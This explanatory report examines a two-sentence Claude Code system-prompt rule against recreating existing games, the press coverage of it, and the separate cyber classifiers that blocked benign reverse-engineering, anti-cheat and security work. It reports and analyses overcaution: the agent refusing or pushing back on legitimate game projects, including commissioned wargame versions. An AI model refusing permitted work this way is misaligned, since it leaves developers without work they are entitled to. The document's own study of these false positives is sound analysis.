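# Legitimate game projects refused under Claude Code's rule against recreating existing games

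## What did Anthropic tell Claude Code about existing games, and why?

In late October 2026 Anthropic, which develops the Claude AI models, added two sentences to the standing instructions of Claude Code, its programming agent, telling it to keep building original games but not to recreate specific existing ones. Independent developers soon complained that Claude Code was refusing projects they had a right to build, and Anthropic loosened the rule in early November. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic loosens Claude's game cloning ban*, Claude now offers an original game in the same genre when someone asks for a copy. The evidence for these events is limited to a small number of public complaints, press reports that often rely on one another, and posts by a single Anthropic employee, so the reliability of each claim depends heavily on who reported it and whether anyone checked.

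### Claude Code and its standing instructions

Anthropic's *Overview* defines Claude Code as a tool that "reads your codebase, edits files, runs commands". A developer can ask it in ordinary English to fix a login bug, for example, and it searches the project for the relevant files, changes several of them and runs the tests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* contrasts this with older assistants that see only the open file. An agent with access to a whole game project can also come across the working title, the design notes and the names of the artwork files, any of which may make the project look like a copy of an existing game.

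Before the developer's request, the model reads the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that Anthropic writes for every session. In *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models*, a post from July 2026, Anthropic acknowledges that these instructions serve many different requests, so they cannot be as specific as a single one. Someone writing a line about games must write it for studios, hobbyists and pirates alike, without knowing which of them will be typing. Anthropic had been shortening Claude Code's system prompt that summer, and had cut more than 80% of it for its newest models without scoring lower on its coding tests.

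An instruction of this sort is not a filter, although some of the press used that word. A filter is a separate program that inspects requests or answers and blocks some of them. A line in the system prompt is just text, which the model has to interpret and apply to the project in front of it, and it may do so well or badly. (Anthropic does run separate checks against hacking, and some of the blocks that developers reported that month came from those.)

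Anthropic delivered the new sentences to users through a server-side flag, a switch on its own servers that changes how an installed program behaves without an update for the user to accept or decline. The *Feature Gates Guide*, an unofficial handbook to Claude Code, separates settings that users can change from flags that only Anthropic can turn on for an account, such as "tengu_session_memory". "Tengu" is the internal project name for Claude Code, according to *Feature flags*, another unofficial guide. *Claude Code's Secret Features*, an analysis of leaked source code, counts more than 500 of these flags. The one that carried the game rule, "tengu_heron_brook", therefore looks ordinary, and nothing in its name indicates that it concerns games.

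### The two sentences

The YouTuber Chasm made the text public in a post on X, which Parreno (2026) quoted in full on 30 October in *Anthropic Cracks Down On Claude Vibe Coding Ports And Decompilations*. Chasm wrote that Claude Code began receiving the rule from Anthropic's servers "around Oct 27", under the "tengu_heron_brook" flag, and that users had no setting to turn it off.

The first sentence lets Claude build "original games, games in a genre", and "games from the user's own designs and ..." (the artwork, sound and other material that go into a game). The second is the prohibition: "Don't build a recreation of a specific existing game". A clause at the end closes off an obvious workaround by applying the ban to a recreation "even if it is renamed or called original".

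A new platform game with its own characters is clearly allowed, and a copy of a famous one under a different title is clearly not. Other cases are harder to classify. Takahashi (2026), in *Anthropic may be cracking down on use of Claude*, gives a "match-3 game like Candy Crush" as an example of what Claude Code can build surprisingly fast. That request includes both a genre, which the rule's first sentence permits, and a specific existing game.

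The two sentences do not mention ports (versions of a game for a machine it was not made for), decompilation or reverse engineering (working out how a finished program functions without its original source code). The coverage often implied otherwise. Parreno's headline described Anthropic as cracking down on ports and decompilations. Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Clamps Down On AI Game Clones In Strict Claude Update*, described a clampdown on attempts to clone, reverse-engineer or recreate games. Leong also wrote of users who disguise a project by altering its metadata, which the rule does not mention. GamesRadar+'s *Amid Steam's battle with AI clones, Claude stops users from "recreating" games* was more careful, saying only that the rule should "in theory" stop ports and the like. A port may well count as a recreation, but the model had to interpret that word itself.

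### Who confirmed the rule, and when

Anthropic confirmed the rule on 30 October, the same day as Parreno's article. Addy Osmani, a member of Anthropic's technical staff, replied to Chasm on X that the company had "added two sentences to Claude Code's prompt on Opus 5.5". Claude Code can also run other models, so the rule was narrower than Chasm's post suggested. Osmani wrote that original games, genre games and games from a user's own designs and assets "are meant to keep working", and that the company would keep adjusting the balance. He asked anyone whose own work Claude had turned down to "send it my way".

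Osmani's post establishes that the rule existed, how long it was, which model it applied to and what reason Anthropic gave for it. It does not repeat the rule's text, the flag's name or the date of 27 October, so Chasm remains the source for those. The text is probably accurate, because Osmani, replying to a post that displayed it, gave the same number of sentences and the same list of permitted games and corrected nothing. The date is less certain. One developer who complained on the code-hosting site GitHub on 30 October also put the change at around the 27th, but may have taken the date from Chasm.

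Some readers probably thought Anthropic had stayed silent. In Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude AI blocks video game cloning and reverse-engineering*, dated 31 October, Bruno Ferreira still treated the rule as an allegation. He probably wrote before Osmani replied, since Tom's Hardware's follow-up of 2 November, *Anthropic confirms new Claude Code limits to prevent game cloning*, places the reply just after "Friday's report", and Friday was 30 October. On 1 November, Constantin (2026), in *Claude Code now refuses to help build copies of existing games*, reported that Anthropic had not announced a change, and cited Tom's Hardware for the lack of any official statement. That report was already out of date, because Osmani had posted two days earlier.

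Constantin was right, though, that the changelog, the public list of changes to Claude Code, did not mention the rule. A change made by server-side flag does not need a new version of the program, which may be why no entry appeared. Takahashi reported on 1 November that when the trade site Game Developer asked about the rule, an Anthropic spokesperson referred the site to Osmani's post, so the post is the company's official answer. The fair complaint is the smaller one that users found the rule before Anthropic told them about it.

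### "Someone else's" game and an "existing" game

Osmani wrote of "someone else's specific game", but the published rule refers to "a specific existing game" without specifying whose, a difference that matters to developers.

Suppose a developer wants to rebuild a puzzle game that they made and released in 2012. Osmani's wording allows this. Under the rule's wording, both sentences apply. Claude should build from the game because it is the user's own design, but should not recreate it because it is a specific existing game. The rule doesn't specify which sentence takes priority, so Claude has to infer it. A sensible reader would guess that ownership decides it, and Claude may interpret the rule the same way.

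Contract work is more clearly prohibited. If a publisher hires a programmer to bring one of its old games to phones, the programmer is recreating an existing game from the publisher's designs. The permission for the user's own designs does not cover that job, so it is prohibited. Osmani's wording would not permit it either, because the game belongs to someone else. The reason Osmani gave was infringement, which is not a concern here because an owner who commissions a new version of a game has consented to it. But the two sentences that Chasm published include neither a reason for the prohibition nor an exception for consent.

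Anthropic appears to have handled a similar problem differently in its rule on security work. *Claude Code CLI System Prompt*, an unofficial copy of the agent's instructions, includes a passage that likewise permits some security work and refuses other kinds. But for tools that serve both attackers and defenders, the passage requires "clear authorization context" and lists what would count, such as a commissioned test of a client's defences or a security competition. The game rule has no similar clause, which gives users who have permission a way to say so and a reason to expect that it will count.

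### The reason Anthropic gave

Osmani's stated reason was that "using Claude to infringe IP is against our usage policy". IP means intellectual property, such as copyrights, trademarks and patents. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which applies to Claude Code by name, does forbid using its products to "infringe, misappropriate, or violate the intellectual property rights of a third party". The ban appears under a heading on illegal activity and covers all users and all uses. Anthropic's consumer terms contain a similar ban.

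That wording comes from a version of the policy newer than the rule. That version took effect on 12 November 2026, about two weeks after Osmani's post, according to ConductAtlas' summary, *Anthropic API Usage Policy*. The version in force when Osmani wrote dated from 15 September 2025, according to ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy*. Osmani's post is evidence that Anthropic took the earlier version to forbid infringement too.

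The policy forbids infringement, which depends on who owns what and who has given permission, while the rule forbids recreation, which depends on whether one game resembles another. The two overlap heavily, and a model can judge resemblance from the files in front of it far more easily than it can judge ownership. That may be why the rule forbids recreation, but Anthropic has not explained it. The policy also says that running into one of the company's real-time safeguards "does not by itself indicate a violation", which a refused developer might find reassuring. That line concerns automatic blocks and not the system prompt, but it would be odd if a refusal by the model were stronger evidence of a violation.

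### Ports, clones and threats

The rule followed months in which copying a game had become much easier. 404 Media's *AI Made Cloning Games Easier Than Ever* describes an older industry of imitators on the app stores, including the French company Voodoo. Its Hole.io reached the top of the charts in 2018 while Donut County, the game its developer accused Voodoo of copying, was still unreleased. AI has since removed most of the labour. In March the developer Freya Holmér posted a 50-second clip of a prototype, a version of Tetris in which the whole board rotates. Within days strangers had produced up to four imitations by "vibe coding", which means describing a program to an AI model and letting it write the code. The maker of one told 404 Media that it took several prompts and roughly a day. 404 Media does not identify the AI tools behind these copies, so they are evidence of the general trend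 and not of what people did with Claude. They also show how hard it is to distinguish a copy from a legitimate variation, since Holmér's own prototype is based on Tetris.

Claude's part in the trend is clearer from the summer on. Axios' *The video game industry's new cheat code* (2026) described playable demos resembling the shooters Call of Duty and Counter-Strike, and many of their creators credited Claude Opus 5 or the Chinese model DeepSeek. One demo was called "Claude of Duty". Notebookcheck reported on World of ClaudeCraft, an online role-playing game that began as a weekend project with Claude and already had nine character classes and nearly 90 quests. The programmer and blogger Willison (2026) judged that vibe coding computer games reached an inflection point in October. He was using Opus 5.5, the model that was given the rule.

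Many game ports also appeared in October. Bhutia explains in *Why Anthropic Stopped Claude From Cloning Games* that hobbyists made many of them by taking a finished game apart and rebuilding it to run on hardware it wasn't designed for. The rebuilding step, called recompilation, translates the game's machine code into new code for another system. A single project could once take years, but AI coding tools cut that time sharply. A PC port of the action game Bloodborne, with multiplayer added, spread widely that month, and GamesRadar+ noted that its credits listed Claude in almost every aspect of the work. Bhutia also describes ArkWeb, which combined two publishers' games in one download by letting players swing through the Gotham of Batman: Arkham Knight as Spider-Man. Other projects put World of Warcraft and Grand Theft Auto: Vice City in a web browser. Parreno reported that the gaming platform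 Roblox banned vibe-coded ports of Halo and Left 4 Dead.

Small developers had their own worries about copying. GamesRadar+ linked the rule to a "battle with AI clones" on Steam, the largest shop for PC games. Valve, which owns Steam, had advised developers not to rely on a single mechanic that others could easily copy. Ferreira's first article mentions extortion by scammers who threatened to turn developers' public demos into complete games before the developers could finish the originals. Takahashi wrote that some companies had given up public testing because so many remakes were appearing.

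Several journalists inferred that all this caused the rule. Ferreira thought it appeared to be a move against the flood of clones. Takahashi suggested that Anthropic might want to reduce its exposure to copyright claims, and Parreno assumed that other AI companies would follow to avoid lawsuits. Bhutia presented the rule as a reaction to the ports. The timing fits, and Anthropic has an obvious reason to be nervous, since its product appears in the credits of an unlicensed Bloodborne port. But Osmani's post mentions only the usage policy, not a lawsuit, a complaint from a publisher or any particular game.

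Anthropic had not always discouraged rebuilding old games. In *Era Online*, a talk at the company's 2026 developer conference, Easterly (2026) described how one person used Claude Code to bring back an online role-playing game from 1999. Claude explored the original, then ported it to modern software. The conference's description does not state who holds the rights to the game, and the project may have had the rights it needed. As worded, however, the October rule would bar the same work unless the game was the user's own.

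### Two kinds of false positive

A false positive here is a refusal of legitimate work, meaning work that infringes nobody's rights. The rule is working as intended when Claude Code declines to copy a studio's current hit for someone who wants to sell the copy. False positives can arise in two places.

Misapplication occurs when the model refuses work that the rule allows. For example, a student might design a farming game with her own characters, map and artwork, and write in her notes that the pace should feel like Stardew Valley, a popular farming game. Claude Code reads the notes, decides that she is recreating Stardew Valley and stops. The model has misread the project, because the rule permits original games and games in a genre.

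Overbreadth is an error in the rule: the model follows the instruction correctly, but the instruction bars something harmless. For example, a teacher might want to rebuild a small puzzle game for a class website, where the game's author has released the code, artwork and name under a licence that lets anyone copy them. Claude Code would refuse, as the two sentences require, because this is a specific existing game and the designs are not the teacher's own. A more careful reading of the instruction would not change that. The case of the developer who rebuilds their own 2012 puzzle game is harder to classify. A refusal there is a misapplication if the permission for the user's own designs takes priority, and overbreadth if the ban on existing games does.

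## Which game projects did developers say were refused?

Developers appear to have publicly described only one refused game project in any detail. It belongs to the owner of Conflict Simulations LLC, who makes digital versions of board wargames and complained on GitHub on 30 October. Anthropic later admitted that Claude Code had wrongly resisted some game projects, and several journalists wrote that many developers were affected, but they didn't name the developers or describe the games.

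### The board wargames

A board wargame simulates a battle or campaign, usually with a printed map, cardboard counters for military units and a long rulebook. According to Constantin, the owner of Conflict Simulations builds personalised digital versions of such games for clients who own the games. This is clearly recreation, since the client wants a particular existing game and would have no use for an original one in the same genre.

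The developer reported the problem in issue 106167 on Claude Code's public bug tracker on GitHub. The developer wrote that Claude Code had begun to receive "a server-side instruction" to refuse game work around 27 October, and that it now refused the work and cited an instruction against reproducing games. In the developer's view, such a rule "cannot tell the difference between piracy and commissioned professional work for a game's owner".

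Constantin quotes the developer here but not Claude, so readers have the refusals only in paraphrase. The developer also called the instruction a "blanket category rule" against games, but it permits original and genre games. The developer may have been simplifying, or Claude may have described the rule as broader than it is. Claude's exact words would help show which happened.

In a later update, the developer said the sessions had actually kept doing the work after the rule reportedly arrived. They began refusing only when the developer asked Claude to check whether the rule affected the projects. New sessions on the same code then refused as well. One commenter suggested that the project's memory or its Git history (the record of past changes to the code) was causing the later refusals, and the developer said they would try to clear it.

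So the work did not stop simply because the rule was introduced. If the earlier sessions already had the rule, Claude had the same instruction and much the same code before and after the developer's question, and the question was what changed. But the earlier sessions may not have had the rule. The date of 27 October is approximate, and the rule applied only to Opus 5.5, so a session running another model would not have had it. If the earlier sessions lacked the rule, the developer's question may have introduced it to Claude, especially if the developer pasted in the text from X. Constantin does not report which model the developer was using or how they worded the question.

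The update makes the complaint more believable, because it weakens the developer's own case and someone trying to exaggerate would have left it out. It also shows that the developer had heard of the rule before any refusal, so the issue adds little to Chasm's evidence about when the rule arrived. The account still rests on one person's word, since Constantin took it from the GitHub thread and does not mention anyone else who saw the project or reproduced the refusal.

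### Whether the wargame refusals were wrong

The phrase "clients who own the games" is ambiguous here. The clients could hold the rights to the games, as a publisher does, or just own copies. "Personalised" versions suggest individual hobbyists with their own copies, because a publisher would more likely commission a single version to sell. But the developer's own phrase, "a game's owner", sounds more like a rights holder, because the developer contrasted it with piracy. At least one commenter on the thread objected that unless the work was for the rights holders, it was no different from any other reverse-engineered port.

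Claude did not misread the rule under either meaning, since the rule bars contract work of this kind whoever the client is, so the refusals are hard to call misapplication. If the clients hold the rights, the refusals are a clear example of overbreadth. If the clients have only boxed copies, whether the refusals were overbroad depends on whether someone who buys a wargame may pay someone else to make a digital version of it. If not, Claude was right to refuse.

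The best-documented complaint about the rule may therefore not describe a false positive. The developer could remove most of the doubt by stating who holds the rights to the games.

### What Anthropic admitted

The better evidence that Claude Code refused legitimate game projects comes from Anthropic. Tom's Hardware reported on 5 November that Osmani had said in a second post about the rule that some users had found Claude Code "pushing back on game projects it should have just built". He said this had happened in the previous week, which fits the period just after the rule was introduced.

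This admission deserves more weight than the press reports. Anthropic had no obvious reason to admit to errors that had not happened, and Osmani was well placed to know whether they had. On 30 October he had asked developers to send him any work of their own that Claude refused, so he may have seen cases that never became public.

Osmani's admission is still vague. "Pushing back" could mean that Claude refused outright, or that it objected, asked for changes and eventually did the work. He referred to "some of you" without giving a number, and he did not say whether Claude had misread the rule or the rule had been too broad.

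Anthropic's remedy is for Claude to offer an original game in the same genre. That would help a user who named a famous game only to indicate a genre, as in Takahashi's example of a "match-3 game like Candy Crush", and who would accept something new. Perhaps many of the mistaken refusals began with requests like this, though the remedy is only weak evidence of that. The offer would not help the owner of Conflict Simulations, whose clients want only their own wargame. Osmani's admission therefore should not count as confirmation that Anthropic thought the wargame refusals were mistaken.

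### How one complaint became many

The claim that refusals were widespread comes largely from Tom's Hardware, where Ferreira wrote on 31 October that many game developers were reporting that Claude refused to work on "their own projects". According to Constantin, Ferreira was relying on a wave of issues on the GitHub tracker. Constantin also read the issues, and chose the Conflict Simulations complaint as the example of a project refused under the rule. If the tracker had held several equally clear cases, a reporter would have had good reason to use them. Much of the wave was probably complaints about other kinds of blocked work, above all reverse engineering, which Ferreira's article opens with.

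"Their own projects" is also ambiguous, since it could cover both games the developers invented and ports of existing games, such as a PC port of Bloodborne. Constantin is more precise, writing that some of the refused projects were ones the developers "say they have a right to build". However, the summary above Constantin's article refers to multiple users complaining about commissioned work, while the article describes only one commission.

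Leong gives a different order of events, in which some developers ran into refusals before Chasm found the instruction. The owner of Conflict Simulations, by contrast, had heard of the rule before Claude refused anything. If Leong's order is right, Claude had earlier refused requests from developers who did not yet know the cause. These cases would be valuable because nobody could suspect that a question about the rule had triggered the refusals. But Leong does not name the developers, and may only have put two undated developments into a natural sequence.

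Press reports about the rule rely mostly on two posts on X, Chasm's and the first of Osmani's. Parreno used only Chasm's post, while Takahashi, Leong and Bhutia used both. Takahashi came to the story through the trade site Game Developer. Because the reports repeat the same source material, their agreement about the rule's wording counts as only one piece of evidence. It doesn't show whether Claude refused a legitimate game, because Chasm's post, as Parreno quotes it, describes the rule and how it was delivered but mentions no refused project, and Osmani's first post mentions refusals only as a possibility.

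Some details became more definite as writers repeated them. Osmani had said only that original and genre games were meant to keep working, but Bhutia wrote on 4 November that they would remain unaffected. Chasm wrote that the rule arrived around 27 October, and Blake (2026) wrote in *Claude Code Now Blocks Replication of Existing Games* that someone spotted it on 27 October.

Blake made a more serious change to Osmani's invitation to send him refused work, summarizing it as confirmation that the restriction had already blocked legitimate work, including security research. Osmani had not confirmed this. Further down, Blake concedes that Anthropic had not linked the blocked reverse-engineering tasks to the game rule, which contradicts the summary. Osmani's later admission partly supported Blake's claim, but it concerned game projects, not security research.

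Other articles counted the same claim more than once. *Claude Now Blocks Game Cloning, and Some Legit Work Too* (Park, 2026) cites Mashable and Tom's Hardware as two sources for the harm to innocent users. It cites Mashable for the claim that the limits hinder legitimate game developers and complicate basic troubleshooting. Ferreira's Tom's Hardware headline from the same day described the restrictions as hitting "legitimate developers and basic troubleshooting tasks". The wording is so similar that Mashable was probably repeating Tom's Hardware, which would leave Park with one source.

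Two days after Park's article, the same website published Mercer's *Anthropic Adds Two Sentences to Claude Code to Block Game Clones* (2026), which drew largely on headlines from Yahoo Tech, Engadget and Game Developer. Mercer took coverage by four outlets as a sign of genuine interest in the games industry, and wrote that the sources consulted did not give the rule's wording, although Parreno had printed it three days earlier. The coverage may well indicate interest, but it adds nothing to what is known about refusals if none of the outlets spoke to a developer whom Claude had refused.

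Tom's Hardware announced direct reports of its own on 2 November, but they concerned reverse engineering, so they do not add a second game to the list.

### Sorting the cases by kind of project

The public evidence varies a good deal by type of project. The last column of the table gives the category a refusal would fall into.

| Kind of project | Public evidence of a refusal | How a refusal would count |
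|---|---|---|
| Original game, or a new game in a known genre | General statements by Tom's Hardware and Leong; Osmani's admission may include some | Misapplication |
| Remake of the developer's own earlier game | No documented case found | Misapplication or overbreadth, depending on which sentence of the rule takes priority |
| Version of an existing game made for a client | One documented case, Conflict Simulations | Overbreadth if the client holds the rights; otherwise possibly correct |
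| Mod that alters an existing game | No documented case found | Misapplication if the mod infringes nobody's rights |
| Unlicensed port or copy | No documented case found | Correct refusal |

The gap in the first row is the most surprising. There appears to be no documented refusal of a plain genre game, such as an ordinary platform game or farming game. The rule permits such games by name, so refusing one would be the clearest possible mistake, and it would be easy to show with a screenshot. The closest example is a request that Blake invented to illustrate how a user might describe a well-known game without naming it. The request is for a top-down fantasy adventure with puzzles, a silent hero and a sword that gathers elemental powers. Blake worries that Claude would build the game rather than refuse.

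Claude may have refused some genre games without a public report. Developers who meet a silly refusal will often rephrase the request, get the game and forget about it, and Osmani had offered the more persistent ones a private route. His admission probably covers some genre games, since he had said these should keep working, but this is an inference from a general statement.

No developer seems to have reported being refused help with a remake of their own game, either. The rule's wording gives good reason to expect such refusals, and Ferreira's phrase about developers' own projects could include these remakes.

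Mods (changes that players make to a game they already have) are harder to classify. Bhutia mentions fan projects that put Mario in Elden Ring and Minecraft in Skyrim. The Mario mod uses Nintendo's character, so it may well infringe somebody's rights, but it adds to Elden Ring rather than recreating it. The rule bars only recreations, so refusing the mod under that rule would go beyond its wording, even though Anthropic's usage policy might forbid the work anyway. Refusing a mod that used only the player's own artwork would clearly misapply the rule.

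The last row contains the work Anthropic presumably had in mind, such as ports of commercial games to web browsers. Bhutia writes that many of the people behind the recent fan projects were using Claude. These projects are finished, so they are evidence of what people could build before the rule, not of what Claude refused after it. Correct refusals are also the least likely to become public, because someone Claude stopped from copying a commercial game gains little by announcing it under their own name. Nobody can therefore work out from the public complaints what share of Claude's refusals were mistaken.

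Constantin also mentions two developers whom Claude Code blocked while they worked on their own games, one on anti-cheat code and the other on a security review. Claude Code's cyber safeguards caused both blocks, so neither is an example of the game rule being misapplied.

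## Which refusals came from a different safeguard?

Claude Code's cyber safeguards, which are automatic checks against hacking, caused at least two of the refusals the press reported alongside the game rule. They probably caused most of the complaints about reverse engineering too. Some of those complaints are older than the rule, and the messages users described don't look like they came from a model following an instruction about games.

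Constantin mentions the two clearer cases, a security review and anti-cheat code (which detects players who tamper with a game). Constantin attributes both blocks to the cyber safeguards but doesn't quote the developers or the error messages. The attribution is plausible because neither task involves recreating a game.

It is harder to tell what the reverse-engineering complaints were about. On 31 October, Tom's Hardware reported users' claims that Claude Code, Opus 5.5 or both were blocking innocuous reverse engineering, including work with a popular tool named Reverse Engineer Anything (REA). A week earlier, Parker (2026), in *Claude's Game Recompilation Capabilities May Have Been Nerfed*, had covered similar complaints from a Reddit thread of 21 October, in whose title the poster accused Anthropic of having "secretly killed the REA train". Parker uses "reverse engineer anything" for an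 ability of Opus 5.5 and doesn't mention a separate tool, so the people complaining about REA may not all have meant the same thing.

Several people in the thread said these requests would "trigger a safety guardrail mid sentence". In one example, Claude told the user that a "safety check" had stopped its response partway through and that it could not produce the write-up again, even reworded. Others disputed that anything had changed, and one said such requests had always been a gamble because "the classifier is just really twitchy". Parker thought the doubters were vastly outnumbered, but a thread with that title would mostly attract people who agreed with it.

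### How the cyber safeguards work

The safeguards rely on classifiers, which Anthropic describes as AI systems that accompany the model and block dangerous or potentially dangerous requests. Because the classifier decides what to block, it can stop work that Claude was willing to do. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes part of this process for Opus 5, the predecessor of Opus 5.5. A probe reads the model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) on every request and sends anything it flags on for a further check.

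For its Fable 5 model, Anthropic sorted security work into four groups. It meant to block prohibited uses, such as ransomware, and high-risk "dual use" work that helps both attackers and defenders, such as writing exploits (code that takes advantage of a security flaw). It meant to allow benign work, such as debugging, and much of the low-risk dual-use work. But it set a "safety margin", so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through. Anthropic therefore accepted in advance that the safeguard would block some requests it meant to allow.

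According to Anthropic's report on the model's testing, Opus 5 had the same safeguards except that it was allowed to look for vulnerabilities in source code. *Introducing Claude Opus 5* adds that "binary-based" scanning, which looks for weaknesses in a finished program, remained off limits because malicious actors are more likely to use it. These documents are only an approximate guide to Opus 5.5, the model in the October complaints, because Anthropic may have changed the boundaries again.

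They do suggest why reverse engineering a game might set off a classifier. Someone porting a commercial game usually has no source code and must work from the finished program, just as someone scanning it for weaknesses would. The two jobs have different aims but share many of their early steps. Anthropic's Fable 5 lists class the reverse engineering of malware as benign, and don't mention the reverse engineering of ordinary software at all. (Whether a particular port was lawful is a separate question, and a cyber classifier is not built to answer it.)

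The anti-cheat block looks more clearly mistaken. Anthropic listed "game modding and cheating" as outside the scope of Fable 5's cyber classifiers, so even a request for a cheat wasn't supposed to trigger them, although another safeguard might have stopped it. Particular words may have triggered the block. it-daily's *False Positives* reported that Fable 5 often balked at low-level programming in C, C++ and Rust, and at words such as "unsafe" or "hook". Cheats commonly work by hooking, which means intercepting a program's functions, so code that detects them is likely to use the word often.

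The security review should probably have gone through as well. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), a help page from October, says all users may review code for security and look for vulnerabilities in their own source code. It also warns that the classifiers may interrupt other work, such as testing whether an exploit succeeds. Constantin's account is too short to show whether the developer's review included such work. If it did, the block followed Anthropic's stated policy.

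### What a blocked developer sees and can do

A cyber block in Claude Code usually comes with a standard error message. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) reproduces one from April. It begins with "API Error", includes the phrase "triggered restrictions on violative cyber content", and links to a form. The wording varies by product. In the forum thread *Cyber blocks*, a user of the code editor Cursor quoted a version ending with the advice to "try a less sensitive prompt".

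When a classifier flagged a request to Opus 5 in Claude Code, Anthropic passed it by default to the older Opus 4.8, so the developer could receive a weaker answer instead of a refusal.

Claude applies the game rule using its own judgment, so it has to explain the refusal in its own words. In the wargame case, for example, it cited an instruction against reproducing games. Claude can refuse this way without a classifier having flagged anything.

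The routes of appeal differ more than the messages do. Anyone who meets cyber blocks on legitimate work can use Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* form to apply for an adjustment under the Cyber Verification Program. A later version of Anthropic's help page, also titled *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), opens the lowest of three tiers, Defense Access, to individuals on paid plans. Applicants verify their identity and describe their security work, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days. Rejected applicants can reapply after seven days. Approved users can report a mistaken block through another form, which Anthropic (2026) described in an email that September.

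Defense Access covers work such as malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities, so the anti-cheat developer might qualify, but someone porting an old game would have trouble presenting it as security work. Work for clients needs a separate approval. The Cursor user applied to Anthropic, which referred them back to Cursor, which had no form. Anthropic acknowledged in an earlier help page, *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet*, that it would sometimes turn down eligible applicants by mistake.

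Even a successful application would not help with the game rule, because the programme adjusts only the cyber safeguards. In Constantin's article, the developer who owns Conflict Simulations says Anthropic's support bot told them that the policy covered all customers without exception. Support later passed both of the developer's tickets to staff, and the developer filed an appeal. The only route Anthropic had publicly offered for game refusals was Osmani's invitation to send him the work.

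### False positives since April

Legitimate users had been complaining about the cyber safeguards for more than six months before the game rule. Helton was blocked in April after asking to find interesting patterns in the options for Git hooks, which are scripts that run automatically when a programmer records a change to the code. The word "hook" may have been enough to trigger the block, although Helton was using an older model than the one it-daily covered.

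That same month, PiunikaWeb reported that security researchers could not continue work that Claude Code had accepted days earlier. Some of that work was exploit development, which Anthropic blocks on purpose unless it has approved the user. Other cases are harder to defend. One developer said that Claude Code returned an error when asked to analyse its own source code. Researchers also found that after something in a conversation triggered the safeguards, even a harmless follow-up could fail until they started a new session.

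The complaints grew with Opus 4.7. SC Media, summarizing a report by The Register, described users whose ordinary programming conversations, structural biology work and security teaching materials had set off the classifier. In the forum thread *Opus 4.7 is unusable. every request blocked by anthropic usage policy*, Cursor told a customer that the error came from Anthropic and that Cursor was seeing many false positives on legitimate code. Cursor's account is useful because it sees the errors of many customers, but it also had an interest in saying the fault was not its own.

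The most detailed list is in an unofficial guide, *Claude Code blocked your legitimate work as a "cyber" policy violation?* (yurukusa, 2026). It cites GitHub issues about loading software onto circuit boards, routine audits of a user's own servers and making one's own software more secure. It also cites The Register's count of complaints, which rose from two or three a month in mid-2025 to more than 30 in April 2026. Its descriptions of the individual issues should count as unconfirmed, because they are yurukusa's own readings and yurukusa sells a monthly digest on Claude Code's failures. The Register's count is better evidence of a rise, but it measures complaints rather than errors, and some of the rise could reflect a growing number of users.

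When Fable 5 came out in June, Dianne Na Penn, Anthropic's head of product management for research, told Fortune (2026) that the company knew the safeguards would block some benign requests at first. Anthropic then loosened them. In July it expected Opus 5's classifiers to intervene about 85% less often than Fable 5's. In September it told Claude Code users to expect around 60% fewer interventions per session with Fable 5.1 than with Fable 5, according to Kelly, who writes for the software vendor Waxell. Both figures come from Anthropic and count interventions of every kind, so they don't show how many of the remaining ones were mistakes.

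### Whether the two had a common cause

Several outlets treated the reverse-engineering blocks and the game rule as one crackdown. Leong and Park both described a single set of restrictions, which Park compared to a spam filter. Tom's Hardware was more tentative, writing on 31 October that the reverse-engineering blocks "may be linked" to the rule. According to Constantin, Tom's Hardware also said the timing of the two restrictions might be a coincidence.

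There are decent reasons to suspect that the two sets of complaints are linked. Both concern Opus 5.5 and arose within about ten days of each other. They also probably come from some of the same users, because someone porting a game could trigger a classifier while reverse engineering it and the game rule while rebuilding it. Before anyone had published the rule, Parker suspected that the surge in browser ports had led Anthropic to restrict reverse engineering.

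The dates suggest that the rule did not cause the refusals in the Reddit thread. The thread began on 21 October, while the owner of Conflict Simulations dated the rule's arrival to around the 27th. Anthropic can turn on a server-side flag for some accounts before others, so a few users might have received the rule early. But that would not explain the messages, because an instruction in the system prompt cannot cut Claude off in mid-sentence. A classifier that checks the output as Claude writes could. Tom's Hardware also quoted Osmani as confirming only two added sentences, about recreating games.

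Anthropic might still have responded to the ports with both safeguards, tightening a classifier on 21 October, when it updated several Claude products, and adding the game rule a week later. Parker guessed the first part of this, but no statement from Anthropic supports it, and the classifiers may not have changed at all. After Opus 5.5 came out on 22 September and set off a wave of decompilation projects, far more people were asking Claude to take programs apart. Even an unchanged classifier would have blocked more of them, many for the first time.

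Two separate safeguards are therefore the better explanation for what users experienced. Whether Anthropic had the same worry in mind for both is unknown.

### Telling the two apart

A developer can usually work out which safeguard was responsible from the refusal and what happens next.

| Sign | Cyber safeguards | Game rule |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Standard error text that mentions "cyber" and the usage policy, often with a link to a form | Claude's own words, citing an instruction about existing games |
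| Where the answer stops | Sometimes in mid-sentence | At the end of a complete reply |
| Model that answers | Sometimes an older one | The one the user chose |
| Effect of a new session | Often clears the block | May not help, as the wargame developer found |
| Where it can occur | Claude Code and other products that use Claude | Claude Code running Opus 5.5 |

The wording is the most reliable of these signs. The new session is the least reliable, because a session that reads the same files can trigger a classifier again. Even a refusal in Claude's own words is not always due to the game rule. Anthropic warns users about both "model refusals and classifier blocks" on security work, so Claude itself can refuse a request that looks like hacking, even if no classifier blocks it. If the reply mentions exploits or authorization but no game, the game rule probably didn't cause the refusal.

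Asking Claude why it refused is a poor way to tell which safeguard was responsible. Claude may guess at why a separate system stopped it, and the wargame developer's refusals began only after a question about the rule. Some safeguards may also leave no sign. Willison quoted Anthropic's apology in June for giving Fable 5 some safeguards that users could not see, which the company called "the wrong tradeoff".

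## How can a two-sentence instruction refuse permitted work?

The game rule can block permitted work because Claude has to decide for itself whether a project is a copy, often without the facts it needs. Studies of similar written rules suggest that models make few mistakes when one rule applies to a request and many more when several do.

### From the rule to a refusal

Claude reads the two sentences about games together with the developer's request, any notes saved for the project and the project files it opens while working. Suppose the developer asks for a better jumping animation. Claude opens the character's code, finds a folder called "mario_test", and has to judge whether the name is a placeholder or a sign that the project is "a specific existing game". If Claude takes it for a placeholder, it writes the animation. If not, it may decline, object or ask what the folder is for, although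 the rule doesn't tell it to ask. Claude may make the same judgement again in the next session, so a long project gives it many chances to get it wrong.

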